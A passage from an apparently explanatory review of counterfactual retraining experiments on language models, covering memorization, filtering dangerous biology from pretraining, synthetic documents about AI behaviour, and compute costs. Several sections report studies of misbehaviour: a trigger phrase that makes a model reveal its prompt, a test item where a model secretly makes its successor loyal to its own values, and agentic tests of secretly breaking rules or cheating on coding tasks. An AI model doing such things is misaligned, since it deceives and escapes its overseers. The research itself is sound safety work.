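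Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so Lesci and colleagues treated each 1,000-step block as one batch and sampled 100 sequences from it. They used the deduplicated models and stopped at step 95,000, just before the models began a second pass over the corpus. Text had its largest immediate effect early in training, when the learning rate was high. But by step 95,000, much of the early text no longer had a detectable effect, and the most recent text had the largest effect. Larger models memorized more and retained it for longer, while the 70-million-parameter model retained nothing measurable.

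They note the conflict with Biderman and colleagues and suspect that it comes from the different measures and statistics used. Repeated text would explain why the measure matters so much. Exact recall picks out mostly repeated passages, and the position of one copy reveals little about when the model saw the text. An average over randomly chosen sequences mostly covers ordinary text. The model had seen much of that text only once, so its position shows when the model saw it.

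The averages describe a batch, not any particular passage. A rise in log-likelihood also does not necessarily mean that the model can recite anything. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* reports that memorized sequences generally have higher log-probabilities, but its evidence does not show that sequences with higher log-probabilities are generally memorized. For a claim about a named book or person, random insertion is the stronger method.

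### When insertions affect one another

The estimate from random insertion requires that each text's score depend only on the number of copies of that text. Bordt and Pawelczyk state the equivalent condition for whole experiments: each experiment's outcome must have the same distribution regardless of which others share the run. They ran ten experiments while training a model on 210 billion tokens, changing 1.8% of the text. The experiments included planting fictional facts, leaking benchmark answers and teaching the model to reveal its prompt when it reads a trigger phrase. Five repeated earlier studies and gave broadly the same results.

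They also developed a test for interference that takes little compute and can be used before the main run. They briefly trained a checkpoint on the text for one experiment and measured the outcomes of all the others. Training on the answers to an easy science benchmark raised scores on a harder one by 6.2 percentage points, which shows that the test can detect real interference. They found no significant effects among their own experiments, but the test was unsuitable for one of them, and a brief test at one checkpoint could miss interactions that build up slowly.

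*Hubble* checked for interference by training three more 1-billion-parameter models, each with only one type of insertion (copyright, privacy or benchmark tests). On its own type of text, each model behaved like the one trained with all the insertions. This suggests that the three types hardly affected one another, but texts of the same type could still have interfered with each other.

Such interference occurred on ELLie, a test of whether models understand sentences with missing words. The standard models scored close to zero, while the perturbed models correctly answered over half of the questions that were never inserted. Many ELLie questions share a first sentence, so inserting one had helped the models answer others. Comparing inserted and never-inserted questions within the perturbed model would have missed much of the effect, and the researchers concluded that they could not use ELLie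 to study dilution.

A milder version of this affected the invented biographies. Perturbed models predicted even biographies they had not seen better than standard models did, presumably because they had learned the template. The figures in the table therefore measure what a model gained from a particular biography beyond what it learned from the others. This makes them suitable for studying memorization, but not for studying how training on biographies changes a model.

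### Properties of a passage and properties of a model

Because insertions require so little extra compute, this design can be used with models so large that few labs could train a matched pair. *Democratizing AI* (2025) further trained existing Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters on groups of Wikipedia pages, and kept one group out as a control. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) used groups of 500 random book passages, with between 1 and 128 copies of each passage. *Apertus* (2025) ran a similar test while pretraining two general-purpose models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Neither model reproduced the inserted passages any better than unrelated ones, even after 128 copies. Their developers had used a training objective meant to prevent verbatim recall, so this result does not show that large models memorize less.

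All these studies measure something that has a separate value for each passage, whereas a general disposition, such as honesty or a preference for stereotyped answers, has one value for the whole model. Every insertion that affects the disposition acts on that one value, so a run with a thousand insertions gives only one observation of it, and no part of the model remains untreated to serve as a control.

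In one experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 0.09% of the training text with arithmetic word problems and found that the model became much better at solving them. Their control was Ai2's original OLMo 2 model, trained on the same text without the experiments. This is a matched pair with one model in each arm, and it was cheap only because Ai2 had already paid to train the control. Bordt and Pawelczyk consider their approach best suited to outcomes that respond strongly to small changes in the data. They warn that changing a large share of the text could alter the model's general behavior and thereby disturb the other experiments.

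For the nurse question, a team could invent a thousand occupations, randomly assign each to appear with "he" or "she", and learn from one run how many examples it takes to create an association. But a model has only one association for "nurse", and many ordinary sentences contribute to it. To learn how that association would differ if the sentences were different, the team would have to train another model.

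## The case for retraining at billions of parameters

Retraining can explain a behavior only if the retrained models are capable enough to show it. A model's choice in a scenario about an AI system facing shutdown is informative only if the model understands the scenario. Similarly, researchers can test whether removing text on a dangerous subject removes the knowledge only if the model would have learned the subject from that text. Some safety researchers therefore train models with billions of parameters and accept few experimental conditions and no repeat runs.

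Researchers also have a reason to include post-training. Most people use assistants and agents rather than raw text predictors, and post-training might erase a difference that pretraining created.

Research on architecture gives this view some support. *Physics of Language Models* studies a small addition to the Transformer that mixes information between neighboring tokens. Its benefit was hardly visible in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. In models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters trained on at least a trillion tokens, the worst run with the addition beat the best run without it at every size. Since the benefit was clear even at 1.3 billion parameters, longer training on better text seems to have mattered more than extra parameters. Even the 8-billion-parameter models, however, could not reliably answer a simple question that requires combining two stated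 facts.

### Filtering out text on dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text about dangerous biology before pretraining can keep a model ignorant of the subject. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Developers usually add safeguards after pretraining, and a few hundred steps of further training can undo them.

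Their models have 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as the Pythia model of that size. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and more specialized text, in a stage they call annealing. There were three main arms:

- The baseline used unfiltered text in both stages.
- The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of keywords. This took out 8.42% of the documents in the first stage and 9.36% in annealing.
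- The weak filter treated the first stage in the same way. In annealing, a trained classifier checked the documents that the keywords had flagged and kept those that looked harmless, so only 4.96% were lost.

A comparison between the two filtered models therefore tests only how strict the filter should be in the last 9% of training.

Filtering also meant that the models had to read a little of their text twice to reach 550 billion tokens. The weak-filter arm received extra scientific documents that the classifier had approved, which kept the share of science similar. Both filters were designed to remove too much rather than too little, so the experiment measures the effect of losing a broad band of biology, much of it presumably harmless. O'Brien and colleagues seem to have trained each arm only once. Their error bars come from repeating tests and later training on the same pretrained models,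 so they do not include variation between pretraining seeds.

The main test, WMDP-Bio, has four-option questions about fairly harmless knowledge related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The team had trained its models only until they reached 50%, just four points higher, so it built two stricter versions of the test. One has 868 questions and leaves out those that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and scores each answer separately, without showing the model the options together.

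The filtered models scored at about chance on the version without visible options. On the multiple-choice version they scored below the baseline but above models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on an unwanted subject. O'Brien and colleagues also tested general knowledge, common sense and reading, and found no loss of ability outside biology. They measured ordinary biology separately, and such a broad filter is more likely to harm it.

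The filtered models also resisted learning the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards could withstand. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid circuit breaking. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms, and that a filtered model can still use information in its prompt.

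One of their failed experiments raises another doubt about the tests. They added text containing false biology to the annealing stage, expecting it to lower the scores further, but it often raised them. They suspect that the biological-sounding text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. If so, a model's score can change without any change in its knowledge of the subject.

*Deep Ignorance* meets only half of the argument for realistic experiments, because its models had no instruction training, which they did not need for answering single questions. The paper's results for further training make it unlikely that ordinary post-training would restore the missing knowledge, but the experiment did not test this on a finished assistant.

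### Later work on filtering

Other groups have since found similar effects with other subjects and model sizes. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. Filtering worked better in larger models, across sizes spanning two orders of magnitude. In the largest, it multiplied the compute needed to learn about medicine by 7,000. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applied filtering to protein sequence models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. Larger models tended to lose more ability. Further training on the removed data restored almost all of it, but took more compute in larger models.

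These studies are mixed evidence for using large models. An experiment with small models would have underestimated the benefit of filtering but still detected it, so a team that only wanted to know whether filtering works did not need 6.9 billion parameters.

Researchers can also use small models to develop the method. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining as well as filtering it out. At 1 billion parameters, the resulting model needed over 20 times as many tokens of further training to acquire that knowledge as a model trained with filtering alone.

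*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that how quickly a model relearns removed information also depends on how its weights represent what it computes, so the missing information may not fully explain the gap between the *Deep Ignorance* models.

### Text about well-behaved and misbehaving AI

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. *Alignment Pretraining*, on which O'Brien also worked, studies one such tendency. The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on this writing might learn that AI assistants behave this way, and then do the same when told that it is an AI assistant.

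The study has four main arms, each training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. The unfiltered arm reuses the pretrained baseline from *Deep Ignorance*, with a new mid-training stage for the last 50 billion tokens. In the filtered arm, a keyword list removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents. The other two arms kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens in each stage. These documents described AI systems choosing well in high-stakes situations in one arm and choosing badly in the other.

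The test consists of 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which the model picks the bad action, averaged over eight ways of presenting them. The researchers used 2,671 of the questions, drawn from articles and podcasts on AI safety, to generate the synthetic documents. They held back the other 1,503, which came from a textbook.

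All four models then received the same post-training, with two passes through 2.15 million example conversations followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows misalignment scores in percent, measured after post-training and without a system prompt.

| Arm | Article questions, before post-training | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, before | Textbook questions, after |
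|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 35 | 40 | 29 |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31 | 31 | 22 | 25 |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51 | 27 | 40 | 19 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 13 | 6 | 10 |

Adding good examples lowered the score from 45% to 9%, a much larger effect than filtering had. Adding bad examples raised it from 45% to 51% on the article questions and had no effect on the textbook questions.

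Post-training reduced the advantage of the model trained with good examples over the unfiltered model from 36 percentage points to 22. It also reversed the effect of the bad examples, so the model trained with them ended up 8 points better than the unfiltered one. The paper suggests that a model that has already learned about a bad behavior may be easier to train out of it.

### What else differed between the arms

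The two arms with synthetic documents are better compared with each other than with the unfiltered arm. They were trained on similar amounts of text about similar situations and differed mainly in what the AI did. The unfiltered arm lacks both the AI's good or bad choices and the thousands of documents about the situations in the test. The two synthetic-document arms were 42 points apart before post-training and 14 points apart afterwards, so by this comparison post-training removed about two thirds of the effect.

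It also suggests that some of the benefit comes from training on text about these situations, whether the examples are good or bad. After post-training, the model trained with bad examples beat the unfiltered model by more than a third of the margin that the model trained with good examples did.

Each arm had one pretraining run, and adding documents throughout training also changed the order of the text. The researchers lacked the resources to run more seeds, and they cite PolyPythias as evidence that training is fairly stable across seeds. That is only partly reassuring, because misalignment scores may vary widely across seeds, as the suite's measures of gender bias did, even if average accuracy does not.

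Seed noise is still an unlikely explanation for the fall to 9%. The researchers trained five more versions with good examples, changing when they added the documents and whether they filtered the other text. All five scored 6% or less on the article questions before post-training. One version started mid-training from the same checkpoint as the unfiltered arm and included the documents only from that point, so a different order of pretraining text can't explain its score of 6%. The 6-point rise from bad examples has no similar additional runs to support it at the same dose and timing.

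The rise from 45% to 51% is also hard to interpret because random guessing scores 50%. The model could have become worse at telling the actions apart without developing any preference for bad ones. Bad examples had a clearer effect at the very end of training. A model trained on 500 million tokens of them in its last billion tokens scored 74%, and still scored 46% after post-training.

Including the good examples only in the last billion tokens lowered the score to 1% before post-training and 15% afterwards, close to the 13% from including them throughout. A researcher could have learned most of this by training an existing checkpoint instead of pretraining from scratch, using a tiny fraction of the compute. The full runs were necessary to find out that including the examples throughout training had little further benefit.

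### What the questions measure

The strong result also depends on test questions that closely resemble the synthetic documents. On average, each article question had about 2,800 documents showing the good choice in a similar situation. The textbook questions provide a useful check, and the score on those also fell, from 40% to 6%. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets in the same two-option format.

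Other results suggest the effect is fairly narrow. Fiction about admirable AI characters worked much less well than the targeted documents, and the researchers say the main reason may be that the targeted documents were more similar to the test. They also gave the models a personality questionnaire. The good examples hardly changed broad traits, and post-training removed most of the differences in darker ones, such as psychopathy.

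The added documents may have slightly reduced the model's general ability. Average performance on seven tests fell from 49% to 45% when training included good examples throughout, including drops of 11 points on two tests of science and physical common sense. The paper calls the overall drop minimal. Without repeat runs, it is hard to know how much of it came from the documents and how much from the new order of the text.

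The researchers accept that single questions with two options are a simple measure. Realistic tests would require tool use and long tasks, which their 6.9-billion-parameter models could not handle. They chose to train several weaker models rather than fewer, more capable ones. Their post-training also left out reinforcement learning and training in extended reasoning, both now common in deployed systems. The models were still too small and their post-training too simple by the standard that motivated the study.

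### Follow-ups with stronger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tried the same documents on a stronger model, similar in size to o4-mini. OpenAI started with an existing pretrained model instead of pretraining from scratch, and made three versions: one trained on about 340 million tokens of the good examples, one trained on the same amount of the bad examples, and one trained on neither. All three then went through reasoning training, including reinforcement learning, but no safety training.

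On the original questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on good and bad examples mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. This fits the result in *Alignment Pretraining*, where training on bad examples also left the post-trained model better than the baseline. On agentic tests where the models could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly.

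These results are evidence against a broad effect from adding this amount of text at this stage. As OpenAI acknowledges, adding more text or starting earlier could still have a broad effect.

Training on other documents may generalize better. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the models should behave. Models given identical fine-tuning afterward could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed.

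In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) investigated how easily later training overrides such an effect. They trained existing models with up to 110 billion parameters on documents about an invented shipping trade. Some described dispatchers who followed a charter of fair rules, and others described dispatchers who maximized profit. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

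When the motives later conflicted, the largest model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 2% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favored profit cut this to 13%, even though the model had been trained on 190 million tokens about the charter. The model still discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so only asking a model about its values would not have revealed the change.

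The effect also depended on the type of post-training. In a 26-billion-parameter model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34% after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. This is good evidence that experiments need realistic post-training, since a study that stopped at supervised fine-tuning would have overestimated how much of the effect lasts.

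The evidence that size matters is weaker. The documents had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model, but Baines and colleagues gave it at most 50 million tokens of them, far fewer than some of the larger models received. They also ran most conditions with only one seed, and their main setting was invented.

These follow-ups test whether the documents from *Alignment Pretraining*, or similar ones, work when added to an existing model. None of them repeats the paper's pretraining.

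### The largest matched pairs

As of December 2026, the largest published matched pair of models trained from scratch appears to be the one in NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). The paper compares two 12-billion-parameter models trained on 10 trillion tokens, one mostly in a 4-bit number format and the other in an 8-bit format. Their prediction errors stayed close throughout, with a small gap late in training.

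In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) compared Ai2's hybrid model with Olmo 3 7B over 6 trillion tokens. They call the comparison "largely clean", despite the other changes to the recipe.

Model pairs that differ in their training text are smaller. *Physics of Language Models* cites NVIDIA's comparison of web corpora, which used 8-billion-parameter models and a trillion tokens. The largest pair by parameter count is probably from talkie-lm, which trained the 13-billion-parameter *talkie-web-13b-base* on modern web pages as a twin for a model trained on text from before 1931.

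The table estimates the training compute of one model in each pair as six operations per parameter per token.

| Source | What differs | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | Number format | 12B | 10T | 7 × 10²³ |
| Merrill and colleagues | Architecture | 7B | 6T | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| NVIDIA, cited in *Physics of Language Models* | Web corpus | 8B | 1T | 5 × 10²² |
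| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtering of biology | 6.9B | 550B | 2.3 × 10²² |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | Text about AI | 6.9B | 550B | 2.3 × 10²² |
| talkie-lm | Period of the text | 13B | 260B | 2 × 10²² |

Each model in NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter pair took about 30 times as much compute to train as each model in the two safety studies. Companies may have trained larger pairs without publishing them.

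Adding parameters does not make a comparison cleaner, as the two talkie models show. They share an architecture and a compute budget, but the one trained on older text does worse on tests of knowledge. According to *Introducing talkie*, removing questions that make no sense from the viewpoint of 1930 roughly halves the gap. The developers suspect that the rest comes from errors in the scanned text and from the different subjects that older publications covered, but a single pair of models can't separate the two explanations.

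## What each design costs

A single training run in these five designs can cost anything from a dollar or two to tens of thousands of dollars. The formula C = 6ND puts all the runs on one scale by estimating the compute each one uses. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way within its own suite of 1,050 models, which covers 25 data recipes at 14 model sizes with three seeds each. The formula covers only one run, and most questions need many. The number of runs depends on how small an effect the researchers hope to detect.

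### One run of each kind

Model names are a poor guide to parameter counts. The largest DataDecide models are called "1B" but have 1.18 billion parameters outside the embeddings, so a run takes 7.1 × 10²⁰ operations rather than the 6 × 10²⁰ that one billion parameters would require. The larger *Hubble* models have 8.3 billion parameters, not 8 billion. The table's figure for a BabyLM-scale run is calculated assuming a 124-million-parameter model trained on a billion words, counting repeats, at about 1.3 tokens per word.

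Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation for a frontier model, because the companies rarely publish the inputs. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts a leading 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. That is one writer's estimate, but it fits Epoch AI's trend.

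Converting operations into dollars requires two more numbers, the operations a chip performs in an hour and the hourly rent for the chip. O'Brien and colleagues report 15,632 H100 hours for each of their runs, which works out to about 1.45 × 10¹⁸ counted operations per chip per hour. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for an H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections. The table applies both numbers to every row.

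| One run | Working | Operations | H100-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM-scale model | 6 × 124M × 1.3B | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 0.7 | $1–2 |
| OLMo 2 7B, 150 steps rerun | 6 × 7B × 0.63B | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 18 | $27–55 |
| DataDecide 1B | 6 × 1.18B × 100B | 7.1 × 10²⁰ | 490 | $730–1,500 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 6 × 6.86B × 300B | 1.2 × 10²² | 8,500 | $13,000–26,000 |
| One arm of *Deep Ignorance* | 6 × 6.86B × 550B | 2.3 × 10²² | 15,600 | $23,000–47,000 |
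| Hubble 8B, larger corpus | 6 × 8.3B × 500B | 2.5 × 10²² | 17,200 | $26,000–52,000 |
| OLMo 2 7B, full first stage | 6 × 7B × 4T | 1.7 × 10²³ | 116,000 | $170,000–350,000 |
| Grok 4 | Inputs not public | 5 × 10²⁶ | 345 million | $0.5–1 billion |

The last row only gives a sense of scale, since a company with its own data centers does not pay hourly rent.

The 150-step rerun uses about one 6,300th of the compute of the original training run. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated each condition five times, so a comparison of two conditions would cost $270 to $550. Making their own checkpoints for the smaller model took more compute than several of the 7-billion-parameter reruns. Longer reruns cost proportionally more. Repeating the last 7% of Pythia 6.9B's training, as in the pronoun experiment, costs $900 to $1,800.

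### Why the bill differs from the formula

Chips can perform more operations than the 6ND estimate includes. O'Brien and colleagues measured about 8.32 operations per parameter per token in their runs, or 3.1 × 10²² in total, mainly because their software saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them. Their chips ran at 56% of the theoretical maximum speed, but the operations included in 6ND accounted for only about 41% of that maximum.

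Few groups can rely on that level of efficiency. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining uses 15 to 35% of a chip's maximum. By their figures, one *Deep Ignorance* arm would cost between $27,000 and $127,000, so efficiency matters at least as much as the chips' rental price. *Alignment Pretraining* gives a cost of $35,000 per model for arms of the same size, which suggests that the lower part of that range is realistic for a team with well-tuned software.

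GPU-hours from different papers are not comparable either. Pythia 6.9B needed about 2,700 A100-hours per 10²¹ operations. *Hubble* reports 7,620 hours for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, or about 1,500 hours per 10²¹ operations, on A100s with twice the memory. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 690 hours per 10²¹ operations on H100s, a newer chip.

These gains have made some old estimates obsolete. Training each of the eight Pythia sizes once took 136,070 A100-hours, more than half of them for the 12-billion-parameter model. Biderman and colleagues estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million, which implies roughly $3 per A100-hour if they meant one copy of the suite. At the table's rates, the same runs would cost $1.1 million to $2.3 million, which is still expensive for a public suite but may no longer be prohibitive.

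Mistakes and preparation also add to the compute a project uses. Biderman and colleagues report a total of 544,280 A100-hours, four times the figure for one suite, because the project trained two copies of the suite for each of two releases. Their estimate assumes that all four ran at the speed of the final runs, but the first two lacked a later software improvement and probably took longer.

The *Hubble* project used about 200,000 A100-hours. Its eight core models account for about 105,000 of them, assuming that training on five times as much text took five times as long. The runs on timing and interference used another 10,000. The rest went to other model variants, early trials and other project work.

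Preparing the data can also take longer than a count of operations suggests. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their most thorough filtering pipeline takes 0.83% as many operations as a training run. But filtering occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,900 GPU-hours, which is 18% as many as a training run takes. Part of that time went to keyword search on CPUs, presumably while the GPUs were idle. A team needs to filter the data only once, however many seeds it then trains.

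Groups with a fixed number of chips also have to consider how long training takes. One *Deep Ignorance* training run took about five days on 128 H100s, so 32 such runs would occupy the same cluster for over five months. On the *Hubble* researchers' 64 chips, training an 8-billion-parameter model took five days for 100 billion tokens and would take about 25 for 500 billion. Pythia's large batches let its 70-million-parameter model train on 32 chips instead of the four that a conventional batch would have allowed, which shortened training without reducing the GPU-hours.

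### Forty-five small runs or one large one

The five model sizes in PolyPythias add up to 685 million parameters, and van der Wal and colleagues trained nine new seeds of each, so the total for all 45 runs is

6 × (9 × 685 million) × 300 billion ≈ 1.1 × 10²² operations

which is about 90% of one Pythia 6.9B run. For the price of one more large model, then, researchers got ten seeds at five sizes, counting the originals.

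The comparison depends somewhat on how compute is counted. If N excludes the embeddings, the 45 small runs together use only about 60% as much compute as the large one. But they take more GPU-hours, because small models use chips less efficiently and the formula omits a larger part of their work. At the speeds Biderman and colleagues recorded, the 27 runs with 70 million parameters or more would take 36,700 A100-hours, compared with 33,500 for Pythia 6.9B. Adding the two smallest sizes would bring the total to at most about 46,000. It is fair to call the two options about the same, but a group that pays by the hour would probably pay somewhat more for the small runs.

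### How many runs an answer needs

Suppose a team trains two arms several times each and compares their average scores. The number of runs it needs depends on the effect it hopes to find and on the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their seed. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the stated size if it exists, the usual approximation is

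runs per arm ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (sd / effect)² ≈ 16 × (sd / effect)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 2 is there because both averages vary.

Magnusson and colleagues found that, for some recipes, accuracy on most tasks varied between runs of their 1-billion-parameter models with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. Two points is the high end, and each estimate comes from only three seeds, but it is a sensible figure for planning, so the table uses it for both model sizes. Too few runs have been repeated at 6.9 billion parameters to know whether it holds there.

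| Effect to detect | Runs per arm | Cost of two arms at 1B | Cost of two arms at 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 4 by the formula, nearer 6 in practice | $9,000–18,000 | $280,000–560,000 |
| 2 points | 16 | $23,000–47,000 | $750,000–1.5 million |
| 1 point | 63 | $92,000–180,000 | $2.9–5.9 million |

Detecting a 2-point effect at 1 billion parameters takes 32 runs, which together use as much compute as a single *Deep Ignorance* arm. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times the compute.

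The approximation understates the detectable difference when there are few runs, because it treats the standard deviation as known. A team with four runs per arm has to estimate the standard deviation from those runs, and the estimate may be far off. The costs in the first row therefore assume six runs per arm. With three runs per arm, as in DataDecide, the approximation gives a detectable difference of 4.6 points on one task. Allowing for the uncertain standard deviation raises this to about 6 points.

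With one run per arm, a team has to take the standard deviation between seeds from other experiments. If it is 2 points, two identical arms will differ by more than 5.5 points only one time in twenty. On O'Brien and colleagues' stricter multiple-choice test, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strongly filtered one 34.7%, and the weakly filtered one 33.9%. The 8.5-point gap between the unfiltered and strongly filtered models is hard to attribute to the seed unless the test is much noisier than those in DataDecide. One run per arm was therefore a reasonable way to test whether filtering lowers the score. It could not show whether the two filters differ in effect, because confirming a gap of less than a point would take nearly 100 runs per arm, at a cost of several million dollars.

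Reducing the standard deviation often takes less compute than adding runs, because halving it cuts the number of runs needed by three quarters. Part of the variation comes from the test rather than the model, so adding test questions helps. Averaging scores over several late checkpoints also helps and requires no extra training. Magnusson and colleagues averaged over the last 10% of checkpoints for this reason when they fitted curves to prediction error.

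Pairing can reduce the number of runs further. If each treated run shares a starting checkpoint with an untreated one, and their scores have a correlation of ρ, the number of pairs needed falls to roughly 16 × (1 − ρ) × (sd / effect)². With a correlation of 0.75, a team needs four pairs instead of 16, though the warning about small numbers applies here too. Partial reruns benefit from this as well as from being short. Pairing two runs from scratch with the same seed may help much less, because small differences have all of training to grow.

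Published estimates of the standard deviation are scarce for larger models because they take a lot of compute to produce. The ten 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models that van der Wal and colleagues mention took about 9 × 10²² operations to train, as much as four *Deep Ignorance* arms. All ten belong to one arm, so they can be used to estimate noise but not an effect.

### More factors and more tuning

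Every extra factor multiplies the number of runs. The three two-way factors in *Hubble* require eight models. DataDecide's 1,050 models took roughly 8 × 10²² operations, about as many as three or four *Deep Ignorance* arms. The 75 runs at the largest size, 7% of the models, used about two thirds of that compute. Magnusson and colleagues saved compute by stopping most of the repeat runs at smaller sizes early.

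A factorial design needs few training runs if the factors act independently, because every run contributes to every comparison. For instance, all eight core *Hubble* models help estimate the effect of corpus size. Testing whether one factor changes the effect of another needs many more runs.

To test whether filtering works better in a larger model, a team has to measure its effect at two model sizes and compare the results. The comparison includes noise from four groups of runs, filtered and unfiltered at each size. Detecting a 2-point change in the effect therefore takes about 31 runs per group, or roughly 126 in total, compared with 32 in total to detect a 2-point effect at one size. Many of the most interesting questions about model size require this kind of comparison, and hardly any published experiment has enough runs to answer them for small effects.

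Tuning each arm separately multiplies the cost again. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) needed 256 hyperparameter combinations at each size to fit an accurate curve of prediction error against size. Doing that for two arms at 1 billion parameters would take 512 runs and cost $375,000 to $750,000.

The same search takes very little compute at small sizes, provided that the training text shrinks in proportion to the model. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one 1-billion-parameter run then takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million parameters, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. At 134 million parameters, a search over 256 combinations takes as much compute as four 1-billion-parameter runs. At 34 million, it takes a quarter of the compute of one such run.

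They used this to compare two places to put a transformer's normalization layers, which keep its internal values in a steady range. They trained 1,535 models with 4, 34 or 134 million parameters. By their conversion, the total is equivalent to 4.6 runs at 1 billion parameters, and the 256 largest models account for nearly all of it.

If every model is trained on the same amount of text, as in Pythia, compute grows only in proportion to size. One 1-billion-parameter run then takes as much compute as seven or eight runs at 134 million parameters, instead of 64. Fixing the amount of text makes the sizes easier to compare in one respect, but it gives up most of the compute saved by using small models.

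### What companies spend on experiments

Companies that build language models also spend far more on finding out what works than on the final training run. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, compared three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and 9.6% of that went to the final runs of released models. The share was 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

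Besides experiments, the remainder includes generating synthetic data, basic research and training models that the companies never released. The figures are also uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and leaving out that family of models reduces it to about 12%. The shares also measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run does, so they probably account for a smaller share of computing operations than of spending.

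Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* attributes the pattern to the compute needed to test whether a new method still works at larger scale. These tests closely resemble counterfactual retraining. But a company wants to know which option to choose, and can stop as soon as one is clearly good enough. It has less reason to run the extra seeds that would show how large the difference is, or to publish the result.

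### Who can afford which question

An academic group with $20,000 to spend on rented chips could buy about 8,900 H100-hours at $2.25 each. That would pay for either one complete run of Pythia 6.9B, with almost nothing left for a second arm, or 18 runs at 1 billion parameters. With nine of the smaller runs in each arm and a standard deviation of 2 points, the group could detect an effect of about 3 points.

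The same money would train many more BabyLM-scale models. Misra and Mahowald's 60 or so models would cost $100 to $200 at the table's rates, assuming about 100 million parameters each, and under $1,000 even if the chips ran at a fifth of the efficiency. For such work, the researchers' time is the main expense. For the nurse question, the group could rerun the last 7% of Pythia 6.9B seven times with altered pronouns and seven times without. This would be a good test of a late change in the text, on a model too large for any academic group to train easily from scratch.

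*Deep Ignorance* shows roughly what a public institute can afford. EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute ran the project, and a computing contract worth $476,000 covered all its pretraining. At $2.25 an hour, that would buy about 13 full arms at one run each. A team could use the money to try a dozen different filters and documents once each, or to run two arms with six seeds each, which would detect an effect of about 3.6 points if the standard deviation is 2. Trying several arms was probably the better use of the money because so little was known about filtering. An institute that had to advise a government on whether a particular filter does modest harm to ordinary biology would need the repeated runs.

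A frontier laboratory could do both many times over. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, though that budget also has to pay for serving its users. Training two 6.9-billion-parameter arms with sixteen seeds each would take at most 0.003% of the budget. The same experiment with runs of 10²⁵ operations, about 1% of the training compute of a current frontier model, would cost $330 million to $660 million at the table's rates, or roughly 1% of the budget.

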